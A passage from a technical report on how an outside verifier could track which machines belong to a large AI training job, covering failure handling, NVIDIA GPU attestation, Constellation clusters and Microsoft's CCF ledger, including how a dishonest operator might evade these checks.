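The operator may not learn which evicted machines were faulty until much later. In one case, a job hung while ByteDance was evaluating the model, and ByteRobust evicted six machines. After several days of tests, engineers found that two of them had defective GPU cores. When the view changed, an honest record could only have listed all six as suspected. Earlier entries in a view chain must stay unchanged, so the operator would have to record the finding in a later entry that refers back to the eviction.

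Replacements come from a pool of standbys. ByteRobust estimates how many machines are likely to fail at the same time and keeps enough standbys to cover 99% of cases, which is four for a job with 1,024 machines. Each standby installs its software, checks its own health and goes into a low-power sleep until the job needs it.

This arrangement would suit attestation because a verifier could examine the four standbys in advance and then ask for only a short, fresh confirmation when one joins. The health check could not replace that examination, because the operator's own software runs it and it tests whether the machine works without establishing its identity. The pool can also run out. Wan and colleagues simulated the failure of a network switch, which took out 32 machines at once. Most of the replacements would then have to come from elsewhere, and the verifier might never have examined them.

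### How operators find slow machines

A straggler is a worker that takes longer than the others to finish its share of a step. Because the others must wait, one straggler can slow the whole job. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job with about 4,000 GPUs in which the time per step rose from 4 seconds to more than 200. Engineers compared how long each GPU took to run the same operations, found the slow GPUs and excluded their machines, and the job returned to its normal speed.

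One slow machine slows all the others, so overall speed does not show which machine is the cause. Meta's diagnostic tool therefore collects waiting times from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. The GPU that spends the least time waiting for the others is probably the straggler, because it is the last to arrive. ByteRobust compares stack traces every 10 seconds and flags the parallel group with the most outliers. After five rounds it evicts the group with the most flags, so it can remove eight machines after less than a minute of observation.

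Amazon's system is more cautious. Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026), in *Guard*, compare each machine's temperature, clock speed, power use and network traffic with those of its peers in the same job. Guard flags a machine only if several of these measurements stay unusual for some time. The response depends on how much the job has slowed down:

- With no slowdown, the machine stays in the job under closer watch.
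- With a slowdown of about 10%, the operator waits until the next checkpoint to replace it.
- With a slowdown of 20% or more, the job restarts at once with a replacement.

After removal, the machine runs test workloads for one or two hours. If it passes, it goes back into the pool and can rejoin the job. If a machine enters the repair process three times in a week, a staff member marks it for permanent removal.

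Guard flagged 12.4% of a sample of 1,000 healthy machines and missed 7.8% of 1,000 slow ones. At these rates, if an operator used it on 1,000 machines of which 100 were slow, it would flag about 92 slow machines and 112 healthy ones. Removing a healthy machine as slow is therefore an ordinary error and does not show that the operator is dishonest.

Slow jobs often have no faulty machine. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied 3,079 ByteDance jobs from early 2024, each with at least 128 GPUs. They simulated how fast each job would have run if all its workers had been equally quick. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower, but problems with individual workers explained most of the slowdown in only 1.7% of those slow jobs. More common causes were an uneven division of the model's layers, training texts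 of very different lengths and pauses while the software cleared unused memory. When a few bad workers were responsible, though, jobs took about three times as long as they should have. Because slowness has many possible causes, a record that gives "slow" as the reason for a departure should include the measurements.

Operators do not always record why they exclude a server. On the Korean cluster, large jobs ran on 60 of the 63 servers. When operators distrusted a server, they started a small job on it so that the scheduler would consider it busy. Lablup had to infer these exclusions by comparing the times of the small jobs with the times when each server was missing from the large ones. For one server the overlap was 100%, which suggests deliberate exclusion. For another it was 4%, so the scheduler had probably just picked 60 other servers. A verifier who saw only the scheduler's log would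 have concluded that the first server was busy with other work.

Repeated departures by the same server are also normal. Over 73 days, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. A verifier who treated frequent departures as a sign of cheating would raise many false alarms about a few unreliable machines.

### New code on the same machines

Some interruptions change the code the machines run but not the cluster's membership. ByteRobust can install new code without replacing the machines or rebuilding their software environment, which Wan and colleagues call a hot update. On 16,384 GPUs, a hot update took 65 seconds, while rescheduling the whole job took 768. ByteRobust can also roll back to an older version if the new code causes a failure. Hot updates and rollbacks made up 77 of 300 recorded incidents in the two large jobs.

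A view chain that recorded only machines would miss these changes. If a verifier instead checked the training code against one fixed reference value, every machine in the job would fail the check after an honest update. The operator would have to supply a new reference value for each update, and the record would have to show the step at which it took effect.

ByteDance often combines code updates with machine replacements. Urgent fixes go in immediately, but other updates wait for the next failure, or for 24 hours by default if no failure comes first. This saves a restart, but during a single interruption a machine may leave, a standby may replace it and all the machines may receive new code. ByteRobust stores all code changes in a database so that engineers can trace them, and the operator could use these entries to fill in the software part of a view record.

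### What a view record has to distinguish

The practices at Meta, ByteDance, Amazon and the Korean cluster suggest six entries for a view record. Maintenance is one of them because it caused 42 of the 678 interruptions that Meta counted when training on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Entry | What happened | What else the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | The machine stopped or reported an error | The error code and the last step it completed |
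| Slow | The machine worked but held up the others | Its measurements and those of its peers |
| Suspected | The machine left with a group that may contain a fault | The other machines in the group and, later, the verdict |
| Under maintenance | The operator took the machine out for planned work | The expected return time and any parts that changed |
| Replaced | Another machine took over its place | The new machine's hardware identity and fresh evidence |
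| Software changed | The machines received different code | The old and new measurements and the first step with the new code |

These entries need separate fields rather than a single "reason" field, because a machine can fail, a standby can replace it and the code can change, all in one view change. Membership and contribution also need separate fields.

Some reasons for leaving are easier for a verifier to check than others. A machine that is slow, suspected, or about to go into maintenance can usually still sign a final statement about its own state, and a verifier could require one before accepting the departure. A failed machine may be unable to sign anything, so "failed" is the easiest label for a dishonest operator to misuse.

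## Attesting groups of machines today: NVIDIA racks and Constellation clusters

When a standby replaces a failed machine, the view record must include the standby's hardware identity and fresh evidence of its state. NVIDIA's GPUs and switches can produce both. Constellation, made by the software company Edgeless Systems, also marks each machine that joins a cluster. The NVIDIA and Constellation products protect a customer's data from the company that hosts it. An outside verifier of AI training has a different concern, because the operator who might cheat is often both the customer and the host.

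### One GPU and its processor

NVIDIA's confidential computing starts with a confidential virtual machine (VM). The server's processor encrypts the VM's memory so that the server's owner cannot read it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis, describe how a GPU of the Hopper generation, such as the H100, becomes part of this protected environment:

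1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it mixes the secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. Different firmware would give a different key.
3. The GPU and its driver inside the VM agree on a session key, which encrypts the traffic between them.
4. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It then requests a report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key, and compares the measurements in it with NVIDIA's reference values.
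5. If everything matches, the GPU can start running programs.

The processor separately signs a quote, a statement of the software the VM loaded at launch. On Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, a verifier also checks the processor's quote together with the GPU's report, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

A verifier cannot assume that a running GPU has been attested. The driver blocks work until a "ready" setting is on, but NVIDIA (2025) notes that users can turn this setting on by hand. An operator with administrator rights could therefore start training without the checks in the first four steps.

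### Relay and substitution attacks

A valid GPU report does not show which server the GPU is in, which makes relay attacks possible. Suppose server C contains a GPU with altered firmware. When the verifier sends a nonce, C's software forwards it to a genuine GPU in another server, X, and presents that GPU's reply as its own. C passes because the signature is valid and the nonce matches. In a substitution attack, the operator replaces a component and lets the verifier believe the original is still there.

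Relaying becomes harder when the processor's signature also covers the GPU's evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this by putting the GPU report inside the processor's quote. X's report could then pass as C's only if the software in C's VM had accepted it. The quote includes a measurement of that software, so the verifier can check that it is a version that accepts reports only from the VM's own GPUs.

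The same system accepts later requests from a VM only if they come from the same internet address. This makes it harder for someone who rents out hardware to move the VM or replay its messages from elsewhere. The check would do little to stop the operator of a training cluster, who assigns the addresses.

Intel's client sends the processor's quote and the GPU reports as separate items instead. Intel also allows the GPU to be in a different server from the VM, so the signed token that comes back does not by itself prove that they are in the same machine. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a Blackwell GPU and a processor that supports the feature can encrypt their connection in hardware and bring the GPU directly into the VM's protected environment.

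A verifier who keeps old results can detect many substitutions, because Intel's token identifies every GPU. If server C returns from repair with seven familiar identifiers and one new one, the operator has replaced one GPU. The token does not show where the old GPU went.

The limits of these defences matter more when the attacker is the operator. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the hardware should resist basic physical attacks, such as a device that listens in on the wiring. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks, which an operator who owns the building has plenty of time to attempt. They also exclude denial of service. An operator can cut a machine's power or network at any time, and to a verifier this looks like a failure.

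### From eight GPUs to a rack

A typical Hopper server has eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that connect the GPUs to each other. NVIDIA provides a tool that attests all 12 chips as a group. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the tool counts the chips, checks that each is in the right mode, attests the GPUs and then attests the switches. Finally, it checks that the chips are securely connected in the expected arrangement (the topology) and turns on the "ready" setting.

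NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run that used one nonce for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches. The tool generated both nonces itself, so an outsider could not confirm from the log alone that the run was recent.

NVIDIA supports this mode only if all eight GPUs and all four switches belong to one VM, so the group's boundary is fixed. Hopper GPUs send data to each other unencrypted in this mode, while Blackwell GPUs encrypt it.

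A training job has to connect many such servers, and the topology check doesn't cover those connections. Large training jobs commonly exchange gradients between servers using GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network adapter read a GPU's memory directly. In August 2025, NVIDIA still listed this feature as incompatible with confidential computing.

NVIDIA presents the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment", as quoted in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The rack encrypts the connections between all its GPUs and processors, but VentureBeat treated its attestation as still unproven in production.

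It is harder to collect evidence from a rack than from a server because a rack can run several operating systems, each controlling some of the chips. Nertney and Gilson mention a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing on Vera Rubin, but their summary does not explain how it combines the evidence.

NVIDIA has published more detail about the switch trays in its GB200 rack, which belongs to the Blackwell generation. A tray is a removable shelf of equipment. According to NVIDIA, evidence from a switch tray comes from two kinds of security chip:

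- Dedicated security chips sign measurements of the two NVSwitches, the processor's firmware, a programmable chip and the management controller, which is a small separate computer for remote administration.
- A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip, signs measurements of the software that starts the tray's operating system.

The management controller gathers measurements from the dedicated security chips. A verifier logs in to the controller through a separate network port, supplies a nonce and requests each component's signed measurements. Engineers call this out-of-band attestation because it bypasses the tray's main operating system. The TPM's evidence comes through a different port. The management controller cannot forge another component's signature, but if compromised, it could omit a component from its list. The operator would normally issue the verifier's login.

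NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends the same standard to Vera Rubin-generation switch chips and several network adapters. NVIDIA publishes the reference values and lets other organisations build their own verifiers. An inspectorate could therefore run the checks itself, though it would still rely on NVIDIA to say which chips are genuine and which firmware is sound.

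NVIDIA provides one set of reference values for both NVSwitches in a tray because they should run the same firmware. During an update, one switch may receive the new version before the other, so even an uncompromised tray can briefly have mismatched firmware. A verifier checking at that moment would need to accept both versions or check again later.

### What a replacement costs

If an operator replaces one GPU in a server, the whole server probably has to be attested again. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers one way of deploying confidential VMs, requires one VM to hold all of a server's GPUs. When that VM shuts down or a GPU resets, the session keys are lost. After the replacement, the new VM has to agree on new keys with all eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's Hopper tool checks every GPU and switch again.

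An operator may also restart a server and attest it again when no machine has joined or left, because the only way to get new encryption keys in the Hopper group mode is to shut down the VM and start another. A verifier should therefore not count every new attestation as a view change.

It is less clear how much of a rack needs a new check when a tray changes. Neither NVIDIA's product page for Vera Rubin nor the summary by Nertney and Gilson gives a procedure or a time for this. A verifier could use the out-of-band interface to query only the new tray and establish whether it is genuine, but it would also need evidence from the old trays that they now share a protected connection with the new one. A cautious verifier might check the new tray's identity at once and the whole rack's connections soon afterwards.

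The best available measurement covers a much smaller case. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that 100 attestations of an Intel confidential VM with an NVIDIA H200, a Hopper GPU, averaged 1.16 seconds each and varied little. The verifier ran on the same server as the VM, so this time includes no network delay, and it does not cover a repair or a restart. NVIDIA's sample run for eight GPUs and four switches has no timings.

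Even if a full server took several times as long, the check would be short compared with most recoveries. In Meta's system, a failed replica is offline for about 10 minutes while the others train, so its servers could attest in that time without adding to the stall. When a machine leaves and none joins, as in ElasWave's repairs, there is no new hardware to attest.

The number of servers is a bigger problem than the time each check takes. Checking the 1,024 servers of a returning replica at Meta one after another, at 1.16 seconds each, would take 20 minutes, twice as long as the repair. Running ten checks at a time would cut this to two minutes. At Meta's failure rate, rechecking every server would take more than 26 hours of checks per day, so a verifier would need to run at least two in parallel.

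The verification service can also become a bottleneck. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service responds slowly, the nonce may expire before the check is complete, and that NVIDIA may limit requests from users without an access key. A thousand servers requesting verification at once would put a heavy load on the service. Intel and NVIDIA both offer verifiers that customers can run locally, but Intel's still fetches reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

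### NVIDIA's daily fleet check

Attestation is "typically a one-time startup event", according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, although NVIDIA's release notes recommend repeating it regularly. Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's free monitoring service for data centres, repeats it once a day or on demand. A program on each server collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to NVIDIA's verification service. The operator sees a pass or fail for each GPU in an inventory of the whole fleet.

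This is useful to an outside verifier because NVIDIA receives the evidence directly from machines across the fleet. If the operator agreed to share the results, the verifier would get a daily list of genuine GPUs from a source other than the operator. The list would cover machines that had left a job as well as those still in it.

However, a daily check is too infrequent to track membership. With 160 view changes a day, it would cover one view and miss the next 159. A server could join and leave a job between checks. The inventory also groups machines by location rather than by training job. NVIDIA supports attestation in this service only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so Meta's 98,000 H100s could be monitored but not attested.

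The monitoring data might help a verifier check what machines do after they leave. Fleet Intelligence keeps historical graphs of power use. If a replica was supposedly under repair for 10 minutes but its GPUs drew full power throughout, the verifier would have reason to ask why. Repair tests can also draw a lot of power, so this would not prove an undeclared job. The operator also controls the servers that report the figures, and the service is optional.

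### How a node joins a Constellation cluster

Constellation is closer to a membership system because it decides which machines may enter a cluster. It runs Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many servers, inside confidential VMs. Each VM is a node. Edgeless Systems' *Attestation* describes the joining process:

1. The cluster's owner uses a command-line tool that contains the expected measurements for an approved version of the node software. The tool attests the first node, which starts the cluster. The tool then stores the expected measurements there.
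2. A new node starts. Each piece of software measures the next piece before running it and adds the result to a register.
3. The node opens an encrypted connection to the cluster's JoinService and presents its attestation statement during the handshake.
4. The JoinService checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurements with the stored ones. It admits the node if they match.
5. The node adds the cluster's identifier, clusterID, to register 15.

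Software cannot simply overwrite these registers. It can only extend them:

new value = hash(old value, added value)

A node that has joined cluster P therefore has hash(initial value, P) in register 15. If it tries to join cluster Q, Q's JoinService rejects it because the register no longer holds the initial value. The node cannot undo the hash to restore that value.

The process proves that the node was running approved software when it joined and had not joined another cluster since it last started. It cannot rule out earlier memberships, because TPM registers return to their initial values when a machine restarts. The mark applies to one run of a VM, not to the server underneath, so an operator could shut down the VM, start a new one on the same server and join another cluster.

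Edgeless Systems argues that a user who has checked the first node and the expected measurements has verified the whole cluster "in a transitive way", because the JoinService applies the same test to every later node. A user of a 1,000-node cluster therefore does not have to collect 1,000 statements. But the argument supports only the claim that every node passed the test, and does not establish how many nodes there are or which ones they are.

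The test also depends on where the TPM's registers are. On Microsoft's cloud, evidence from the processor establishes trust in a virtual TPM inside the confidential VM. On Google's, the host's software emulates the TPM outside the confidential VM. An AI company that ran its own data centre this way would control the registers that were meant to constrain it.

Constellation's join test also covers processors and software but not GPUs. *C8s* (2026) describes a similar design for Kubernetes that includes GPU evidence in each node's report and checks it together with the processor's measurement.

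### Leaving, and the missing history

Register 15 does not change when a node leaves. Suppose the owner removes node C from a cluster at 12:20 but leaves its VM running. At 13:00 a verifier sends C a new nonce, and C returns a valid statement that still carries the cluster's mark. The evidence is fresh and accurate, but it shows only that C joined at some time since C started. If C did not reply, the verifier could not tell whether it had left, crashed or lost its connection.

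The registers that Edgeless Systems lists contain no joining time, view number or record of departures either. When the owner upgrades the node software, the new version's expected measurements replace the old ones in the cluster's database, so someone who reads the database later cannot tell from it what test an earlier node had to pass. Because the owner supplies the new measurements, a dishonest owner could approve altered software, admit a node and then restore the original values. Constellation is meant to protect the owner, so there is little reason for its design to prevent this.

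An outsider also cannot confirm that the mark belongs to a particular cluster without the cluster's master secret, which the owner holds, because calculating the expected value requires it. The outsider could still compare statements from two nodes to see whether their marks match, but could not tell how many other nodes had the same mark.

The extension rule could support a better record. If every node extended a register with a hash of each new membership view, its register would depend on all the views it had been through. Nodes A, B and D would extend their registers when C left, while C's would stay at the old value. If C returned one view later without restarting, its register would still differ from the others because it had missed a view. This would require trustworthy registers and software that extends them only for current members. Restarting a node would clear its register, and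 the list of views would have to be stored elsewhere.

### What an outsider could learn about server C

In the four-server example, C fails at 12:20 and E replaces it. The table covers the case where the operator cooperates with the checks but may lie about the membership.

| System | What a check soon after 12:20 could show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA server attestation | E's GPUs are genuine, run known firmware and have the expected connections inside the server | Whether E works on the same job as A, B and D, and when C left |
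| Out-of-band attestation of a rack's trays | A particular tray's components are genuine and run known firmware | Which job the rack is running, and which trays it contained earlier |
| NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence | E's GPUs pass today and C's passed yesterday | What either server did between the checks |
| Constellation, if the verifier has the master secret | E passed the cluster's join test | Whether C is still a member, and who else is |

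A verifier could use NVIDIA's device identifiers to recognise C if it came back, but could not do this with PyTorch's operator-chosen names. Constellation's join test could keep unapproved software out of the job. An operator could use both to support the entry for E in a view record. Neither would support the entry for C's departure, because the evidence from A, B, D and E contains nothing about C.

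## Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework: a ledger that signs its own membership changes

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), an open-source platform from Microsoft, keeps the history that Constellation lacks. Its ledger records the evidence each machine presented when it joined and the decisions to admit and remove it. An outsider can check these entries long afterwards. CCF services are small, though, and the published examples have three or five machines. In AI training, a few machines running CCF would have to keep the membership record for thousands of others that don't help run the ledger.

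### Operators, members and nodes

Microsoft designed CCF for applications that several organisations share without fully trusting each other, such as a payment system for a group of banks. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes how CCF separates the operators, such as cloud companies, who run the machines (called nodes) from the consortium of members who control the service. Members vote on changes under a constitution, a short program that defines which changes are possible and how many votes each one needs. By default, a change needs votes from more than half of the members.

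Each node runs its code in a trusted execution environment, the hardware protection behind confidential computing. One node, the primary, adds entries to the ledger and copies them to the others. If the primary fails, the remaining nodes elect a new one. The design assumes that the hardware's maker and CCF's own code can be trusted. It also assumes that operators may try to read or falsify the data but will not deliberately take the service down. That last assumption is safer for a cloud company than for an AI company under inspection.

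Each ledger entry is a transaction with an ID such as 3.209096. The first number identifies a period under one primary, and the second gives the entry's position in the ledger. CCF calls this period a "view" and the current list of nodes a "configuration", so a CCF view is not a membership view.

### One node joins and another retires

Howard and colleagues tested a replacement on a service with three nodes, n0, n1 and n2, and three consortium members, m0, m1 and m2. They killed n0, which was the primary. The other two elected n2, and a new node, n3, then took n0's place:

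1. The operator starts n3, which creates its own key pair. A hash of the public key becomes its node ID. It sends the primary a request to join, with attestation evidence.
2. The service checks the evidence and compares n3's code with a list of versions that the members have approved. The list is itself in the ledger. If the code is on it, the service lists n3 as Pending.
3. A member proposes to trust n3 and remove n0, and the members vote.
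4. When enough members have voted in favour, a single transaction changes the status of both nodes.
5. A second transaction completes n0's retirement.

The ledger from the test contains these entries:

| Transaction | What it records |
|---|---|
| 3.198408 | n3 is Pending |
| 3.207341 | m0 proposes to trust n3 and remove n0 |
| 3.208098 | m0 votes in favour |
| 3.209096 | m1 votes in favour, the proposal passes, n3 becomes Trusted and n0 becomes Retiring |
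| 3.210844 | n0 becomes Retired |

About 12,000 other transactions separate the first entry from the last, because the service kept working during the replacement.

None of these entries records the crash. Node n0 had crashed before n3 asked to join, but the ledger listed it as a trusted member until the vote passed. A verifier can therefore see when the consortium removed n0 but not when n0 stopped working.

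The removal also needed nothing from n0, because in CCF the members and surviving nodes sign a departure, and a failed machine does not have to. Their signatures prove that they removed the node, but not what its hardware did afterward.

### When the new configuration takes effect

As soon as a node adds the membership change to its copy of the ledger, it treats both the old and new configurations as active. Until the change commits, electing a primary or committing a transaction takes a majority of each. In the test, the old configuration was n0, n1 and n2, and the new one was n1, n2 and n3. Nodes n1 and n2 are a majority of both, so they could complete the change without n0.

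Once the membership change commits, the old configuration no longer applies. Until then, a switch to a new primary can still undo the change, so an outside verifier should accept only committed changes.

A node that is still running has to stay on for a while after its removal. Microsoft's *Consensus Protocol* divides retirement into five phases:

1. The transaction that removes the node runs.
2. The transaction receives its position in the ledger.
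3. The primary signs the ledger up to that point.
4. The signature commits.
5. A further transaction, which records that the removal has committed, commits too.

The last phase exists because a future primary might have no record that the removal has committed. It would still require a majority of the old configuration, and if too many of the old nodes had shut down, the service would stop. Until the fifth phase is complete, the retiring node votes in elections but accepts no new entries. CCF gives the operator a list of the nodes that are safe to switch off.

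A CCF node that crashes has to rejoin under a new identity, with a new key, because its operator controls the disk and could have replaced the stored data with an older version. The same server therefore gets a new ID each time it restarts, whereas a torchft replica can keep its name while its hardware changes. A verifier who wants to recognise a returning machine also needs an identifier for the hardware.

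Operators also deploy new code through membership changes. According to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*, the members first approve the new version, and the operator then replaces the nodes one by one. During the replacement, some nodes run the old code while others run the new version.

### Evidence in the ledger

According to Microsoft's *Built-in Maps*, the ledger's entry for each node includes its public key, status, attestation evidence and the certificates that support that evidence. Another table lists the approved code. CCF leaves its membership and governance tables unencrypted so that auditors can read them.

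Years later, an auditor could therefore repeat the check that admitted n3, using the list of approved code as it stood at transaction 3.198408. Later changes to the list add entries without erasing the old ones, whereas an upgrade in Constellation overwrites them.

The stored evidence describes a node only as it was when it joined. If someone later discovers a flaw in that type of hardware, an old report may be much weaker evidence than it seemed. The draft internet standard *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker who breaks the protected hardware could produce false branches of the ledger. It recommends that clients regularly audit the ledger and fetch new evidence from the nodes.

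### Checking one entry with a receipt

CCF protects the ledger with a Merkle tree. It hashes each transaction, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the Merkle root, is left. Changing any transaction would change the root. At regular intervals the primary signs the root and adds the signature to the ledger as a transaction. No other transaction can commit until a signature that covers it has committed.

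A receipt lets someone check one transaction without the rest of the ledger. In an example from Howard and colleagues, the ledger has ten transactions and the receipt is for the seventh. If d7 is the hash of transaction 7, d56 the combined hash of transactions 5 and 6, and so on, the receipt supplies d8, d56, d1234 and d910. The verifier calculates:

- d78 = hash(d7, d8)
- d5678 = hash(d56, d78)
- d12345678 = hash(d1234, d5678)
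- root = hash(d12345678, d910)

The verifier then checks the node's signature on this root, and checks that the service has endorsed the node's certificate with its own key, called the service identity. Microsoft's *Verifying Transactions* notes that the verifier must already know the service identity. If the operator could supply a different one, they could also supply a different ledger.

Receipts stay small as the ledger grows. A ledger with 160 view records a day, each followed by a signature, would have about 117,000 entries after a year. A receipt for any of them would need at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

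A receipt proves that an entry was in the ledger when the primary signed the root, but the entry may now be out of date. A receipt for the transaction that made n0 a trusted node would still pass every check after n0 retired. To find out which nodes belong to the service now, a verifier also needs the later entries.

Old receipts are still useful for catching a rewritten history. If the operator later produces a ledger that omits an entry, a verifier who kept that entry's receipt can prove that the service once signed the entry. Microsoft's *Receipts* lists two purposes for receipts, auditing the service and proving a fact to a third party offline.

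### Recovery under a new identity

A service can keep running after losing one of three nodes, or two of five. If it loses more, no majority is left to approve anything, including replacements for the lost nodes. The operator then has to start a successor service from a surviving copy of the ledger. One copy is enough, but it may lack the most recent transactions.

The recovered service has a new service identity, so users can tell that a recovery took place. Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* describes the next steps. A member proposes to open the new service, naming both the old and new identities so that the vote applies to one particular recovery. After the vote passes, members submit their shares of a secret that unlocks the encrypted part of the ledger. The service needs a set number of shares, such as two out of three.

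Microsoft explains that the new service also endorses the identities of its predecessors, so a verifier can still check an old receipt by following the chain of certificates. But the chain covers only the keys, and the entry that the receipt refers to may be missing from the new service's ledger.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could exploit this by starting the successor from an earlier point in the ledger. Suppose a CCF service with three nodes records the membership of a training job, and record 41 lists a server that the operator wants to hide. The operator shuts down two nodes, reports an accident and restores the service from a copy that ends at record 40. The members approve the recovery because they have no reason to doubt the story. The operator then has a different record 41 added.

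Birkholz and colleagues suggest that clients check that their latest receipts from the old service match entries in the new ledger. A verifier with a receipt for the original record 41 would catch the operator, but one whose latest receipt was for record 40 would find no mismatch and would know only that a recovery had happened. The new ledger contains the number of recoveries, the previous service's identity and its last signed Merkle root, so that verifier at least knows where to look for a gap.

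An outside verifier should therefore receive every receipt as soon as the ledger issues it. At 160 records a day, this would add very little overhead, and the operator could then remove only entries whose receipts had not yet been sent.

According to Microsoft's *Releases*, CCF version 7.0.0, from April 2026, includes an experimental option that opens a recovered service automatically, without the vote. This would shorten an outage, but the vote is the one point at which people outside the operator can ask what happened, so a ledger meant to constrain its operator should probably keep the vote.

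Training jobs have a similar gap in their history whenever they restart from a checkpoint. *Continuity Receipts* (Nikolaichuk, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes registering the recovery of a digital asset as a signed statement in a public log. Such logs typically record how an asset was built, tested or released, but not later recoveries. An operator could use such a statement to link a restarted job to the checkpoint it came from.

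### Two bugs in how CCF changed its members

CCF nodes agree on the ledger using a modified version of Raft, a widely used consensus protocol, so earlier proofs about Raft no longer applied. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) therefore described the protocol precisely in TLA+, a formal language, and used a program to search through possible sequences of events for any that broke the rules. They also checked that logs from test runs of the real software matched the description.

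They found six serious bugs, two of which concerned membership changes. Microsoft fixed all six before they affected any users.

The first bug was in how CCF counted votes for a new primary during a membership change. It required a majority of all the nodes in the old and new configurations combined, when it should have required a majority of each. Suppose the old configuration is n0, n1 and n2, and the new one is n2, n3 and n4. The primary, n2, has told n3 and n4 about the change but has not yet reached n0 and n1. If an election starts at this point:

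- n2, n3 and n4 vote for n2. That is three of the five nodes, so the faulty count makes n2 the primary.
- n0 and n1 still know only the old configuration. They vote for n0, which wins with two of three.

The service now has two primaries in the same period, and they can assign the same transaction ID to different entries. Under the correct rule, n2 would have lost the election because it had only its own vote from the old configuration.

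The search took 48 hours on a 128-core machine. The bug had caused no harm because Microsoft's operators added and removed nodes one at a time. If n3 replaces n0 and the other nodes stay, there are four nodes in total, and any three of them include a majority of each configuration.

The second bug let a retiring node stop responding before every future primary was sure to have a record of its retirement. This could leave the service permanently stuck. The existing tests missed the bug partly because they used simplified membership changes.

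Both bugs matter for a view chain because training jobs often change several members at once. ByteRobust evicts eight machines together, and a failed switch can remove 32. If a training job's machines voted on their own membership, a rule that worked for single replacements could fail the first time a whole group left. A separate ledger would prevent changes in the training job from affecting who votes, and its few nodes could still change one at a time.

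### Throughput and latency

In their 2023 paper, Howard and colleagues measured CCF's throughput with a simple application that stored and retrieved 20-character messages. With five nodes, it handled 64,800 writes or 881,000 reads a second. A JavaScript version handled 15,700 writes or 90,700 reads a second.

With one node and one user, the service usually replied to a write in 1.2 to 1.3 milliseconds. About one reply in a hundred took 2.3 milliseconds, because the node was also signing the Merkle root. In a larger service, the reply comes before a majority of nodes have copied the entry, so the user has to check later whether it committed.

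These tests used Intel's SGX, a protected environment that CCF stopped supporting in version 7.0.0. SGX slowed the service considerably; without it, the same five nodes handled 118,000 writes a second. Howard and colleagues cite early benchmarks showing 2% to 8% overhead for AMD's newer alternative, which CCF now supports, so current services may be faster.

### A small ledger for a large cluster

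A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has about 12,500 servers. If each were a CCF node, the primary would have to send every entry to 12,499 others and wait for 6,250 to confirm it. Machines that fail many times a day would also be voting on the ledger.

The ledger can run on separate machines from the ones it describes. Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger, which is built on CCF, stores hashes that protect data held in separate database and storage services. *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), by the security company IOActive, describes another CCF service, which runs on three nodes and records signed claims about software and other digital products. A training cluster could also use a three-node ledger.

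The load on CCF would be light. At the tested speed, it could write 160 short records in about 2.5 milliseconds. A record listing all 12,500 servers at 32 bytes each would be 400 kilobytes, much longer than the test messages, but a day's 160 records would total only 64 megabytes. Even if every server in a returning replica at Meta submitted new evidence, the ledger would receive about one submission a second. It could store a hash of each submission, with the full evidence kept elsewhere.

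The members also would not have to vote 160 times a day, because votes apply to changes in the service itself, while view records would be ordinary transactions. The members would vote on the rules, such as which software the training servers may run and which coordinator may report a view change. The ledger's code would check each record against those rules.

CCF's control over its own members does not transfer so easily to a training cluster. A machine outside the configuration has no vote, and CCF withholds the service's private keys from a new node until its attestation passes. The list of nodes is accurate because the service enforces it. But a training job would run just as well if the ledger's list were wrong. A server that the coordinator left out could still receive data and contribute gradients, and the ledger would preserve the false list.

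Running the coordinator inside the ledger service could close this gap, because the replicas and the verifier would then get the membership list from the same place. CCF would be fast enough, since Meta's membership query already takes 700 milliseconds per step. The replicas would also have to run attested software that exchanged gradients only with machines on the list. Otherwise the operator could run a second coordinator and ignore the first.

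A stronger version would follow CCF's method and give each listed server a key for the job's network traffic, with a new key after every view change, so a server not on the list could not read the traffic. This would require encrypted connections between all the servers, which NVIDIA's confidential computing did not support for GPUDirect RDMA in August 2025.

Who hosts the ledger's nodes also matters. If the AI company hosted all three, it could force a recovery at any time by shutting down two of them, and it would have time to attack the hardware. CCF allows different operators to run different nodes, so the company, a regulator and an independent data centre could each host one. The ledger would then keep running if the company switched off its own node.

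## Membership on public blockchains: Psyche's training epochs and light clients

A CCF ledger depends on a few machines whose hosts the parties choose. A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers each copy and extend by fixed rules, so no single organisation can quietly rewrite it. A smart contract is a program stored in the ledger and run by all those computers. Psyche, a network for training AI models over the internet, keeps its coordinator and its list of participants in a smart contract.

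### One Psyche epoch

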